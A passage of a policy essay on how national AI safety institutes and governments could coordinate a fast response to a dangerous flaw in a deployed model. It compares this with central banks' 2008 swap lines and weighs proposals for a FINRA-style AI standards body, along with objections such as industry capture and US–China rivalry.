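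Institutes could make restraint more attractive by offering to help repair the flaw, test competitors' models for it, and promise a quick decision on when the model may return. After the June order, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-vetted partners, which Axios attributes to its wish to avoid what happened to Anthropic. Companies may therefore accept some restraint in exchange for predictability, at least when they know the government can impose something worse.

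### A hypothetical flaw in ten countries

In a hypothetical case, the British institute confirms at 9 a.m. on a Monday in London, 4 a.m. in Washington, that a few ordinary-looking instructions make an American company's model break into hospital computers. The company runs the model on its own servers and offers it in ten countries.

| Hours after discovery | What happens | Who may legally do what | 29 September 2008 |
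|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testers in London confirm the flaw | The institute may test the model but can't give the company orders | Officials could already see the stress in market prices |
| 1 | The institute calls the developer | The developer may restrict the model or switch it off at once | The Fed had encouraged its partners to ask for larger lines, and eight of nine had confirmed |
| 2 | The institute considers warning the other nine members | That depends on secrecy rules and its agreement with the developer | The central banks knew whom to call and what the contract provided |
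| 5 | The US center starts work at 9 a.m. and repeats the test | It may test with the developer's cooperation but can't order a withdrawal | The FOMC's call began at 9 a.m., with the authority to decide |
| 6 | The developer says the flaw is minor and leaves the model on | The commerce secretary may restrict foreign access, and the European Commission may demand information | The Fed announced the new limits at 10 a.m. |
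| 13 | An American order reaches the developer at 5 p.m. | The developer must cut off foreigners or face penalties | The new limits had been in effect since the morning |

If the developer agrees at the second step, the response takes an hour and no government has to use its powers. That would be as fast as the FOMC's call, or faster if one counts the weekend of preparation before the call.

Problems arise if the developer disagrees, as Anthropic did in June. An order like Lutnick's would protect hospitals in the other nine countries from attackers in those countries. But it applies only to foreign nationals, so a developer that had learned to check nationality could lawfully keep serving Americans, including criminals. The export law would then leave the flaw open in the United States, which has the strongest power to close it.

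The EU would not have to wait for the US government. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. That could take longer than a day, because the Commission has to establish its case. In the other countries, the institute would have to find a regulator with suitable powers, such as one responsible for cybersecurity or data protection. None of those regulators would have met the developer's engineers, and some might first hear of the flaw from the news.

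The FOMC also had an easier decision on 29 September than AI safety institutes could face. Larger swap lines would have harmed almost nobody if the danger had been smaller than officials feared. Switching off a model could hurt hospitals that used it to schedule operations, so somebody would have to weigh that harm against the danger of leaving it on, with only a few hours of evidence.

Either of two changes to the case would make most of these steps useless. If the developer had published the model's weights, it could not recall the copies people had downloaded, and institutes could only warn hospitals and help them repair their systems. If the developer were Chinese, a warning might have to go through the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. Delo reports that China's government has extensive powers over its technology companies but divides them among several agencies, some of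 which lack technical expertise.

### Proposals for a stronger Network

Adan and colleagues would give the Network three levels of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes. Associates would join working groups and see selected material, while observers, including companies, would take part in particular projects. CSIS would go further and give more say to members that contribute more money, staff and expertise, which would probably favor the US and the UK.

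Levels of membership could help with confidential warnings, since members could share sensitive material only with institutes that have good security. Votes would help less, because a member that finds a dangerous flaw shouldn't have to win one before calling the developer. Central banks likewise didn't need one another's permission to accept swap lines.

Adan and colleagues also propose a small secretariat, with permanent representatives from the most developed institutes and one to three rotating members. *Safer together* compares three ways to host such a body. Rotating it among countries would spread influence but lose experience at each handover. Keeping it in one country would give continuity but may look biased. Placing it in an organization such as the OECD or the UN would add legitimacy and probably delay. For emergencies, a permanent office in one country seems best, and Britain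 already does part of the job as coordinator. The office could keep the contact list current and run exercises without having power over members.

The hardest membership question is whether to include China. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write safety standards together.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable task |
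|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad group open to countries worldwide | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work |

These ratings concern writing standards, not acting in a crisis, but the division of tasks is sensible. Countries with similar attitudes to risk can agree on thresholds more easily, but an incident plan is of little use if it leaves out a country where an incident may start.

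Adan and colleagues suggest admitting China as an associate, or admitting Chinese research bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory as observers. Researchers would be useful for joint science but poor contacts in an emergency, because many of China's best technical experts, according to Delo, work at institutes that can't demand access to a company's models. The Network would also need a way to reach the government agencies that can, so in an emergency the channel between Washington and Beijing may matter more than a seat in the Network.

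### An American standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would provide most of the new body's funding, and Hassabis told Axios that independent members should make up a majority of its board.

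At first, companies would voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US, wherever the developer was based. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger requires it.

This would fill several gaps by giving the country that hosts most of the developers a well-paid testing staff and, eventually, authority over release. Hassabis wanted the body working by the end of the year. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan in July.

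But the plan is mostly about unreleased models. Hassabis says only that developers would work with the body to fix flaws found after release. He doesn't explain who would decide on a slowdown, or whether a company could refuse to join.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that such an agency could block a release from its first day. That power would be better in an emergency, but Congress would probably have to create it first. A voluntary body could open sooner but have little force at first.

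Nguyen and colleagues accept the FINRA model as a possible starting point but would change much of it. They would separate writing the standards from testing the models, and allow no industry money for writing the standards. Companies would have to commit funding and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. The body would divide its findings into public ratings, confidential reports for the developer and classified details. Allied governments would have reserved seats.

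Those seats and divisions would help the Network most. Foreign officials would know in advance which findings they could see, and a British or Japanese representative would already be in the building when a warning arrived.

### Objections

Rivalry between states could defeat any of these plans. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* asks why China would heed an American standards body and notes that China has called for a global organization open to every country. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis.

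The autumn of 2008 partly supports this, although central banks already had their contract and legal powers. A crisis could persuade governments to cooperate, but they would lose time if they had to invent the procedure during it. Governments that distrust each other can at least prepare contacts and alerts, which give away few secrets. Rivalry is a stronger objection to shared testing and joint restraint, because each side may suspect the other of spying or of secretly continuing its work. Kahn adds that a body controlling commercial releases would not stop a government from building a dangerous model for its own military.

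The risk of industry capture is greatest when companies fund their regulator. Kahn reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief thought its fines were too low, and that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as restricted, it labeled none, though SLCG, a consultancy that works for securities lawyers, counted at least 13 that deserved the label. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of the credit rating agencies before 2008, which collected fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated.

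An independent board and separate funding for standards would reduce this risk, but companies would still supply most of the expertise. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepts starting with voluntary rules only if the body has a clear plan to make them mandatory, and he wants independent audits. His conditions are reasonable because a body that depends on companies for both money and access would struggle to tell one of them to withdraw its main product.

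Emergency duties could also compromise the institutes' scientific independence. If a finding can lead to a model being withdrawn from the market within hours, ministers and companies have more reason to pressure the scientists before they report it. The best protection is probably to separate the two jobs, with an institute publishing how it rates severity and another authority deciding what to order. Scientists would still face pressure, but outsiders could see when a minister ignored their rating.

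The science is also uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues say that no settled method exists for assessing advanced models, and that early results deserve only provisional confidence. An institute that raises a false alarm could deprive millions of people of a service, and its next warning would be less credible. These risks favor starting with small, reversible steps that expire unless someone renews them.

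The last objection is that private firms control the models. The Fed could itself credit dollars to the ECB's account, but no institute can switch off a company's model. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* quotes the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, who does not object to the Paris text but says that voluntary commitments have failed before and will fail again unless regulators follow up on them.

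The June order is a partial answer, because Anthropic complied within hours with a decision it thought was wrong. A government doesn't need its own switch if it can credibly punish a company for not using one. But it needs to hear about the problem, usually from the company. GovAI therefore recommends rules on what data developers must preserve, independent investigations of serious incidents, and trial protections for companies that report early and candidly. These protections could lead to more warnings, but they could also let a careless developer escape some of the blame.
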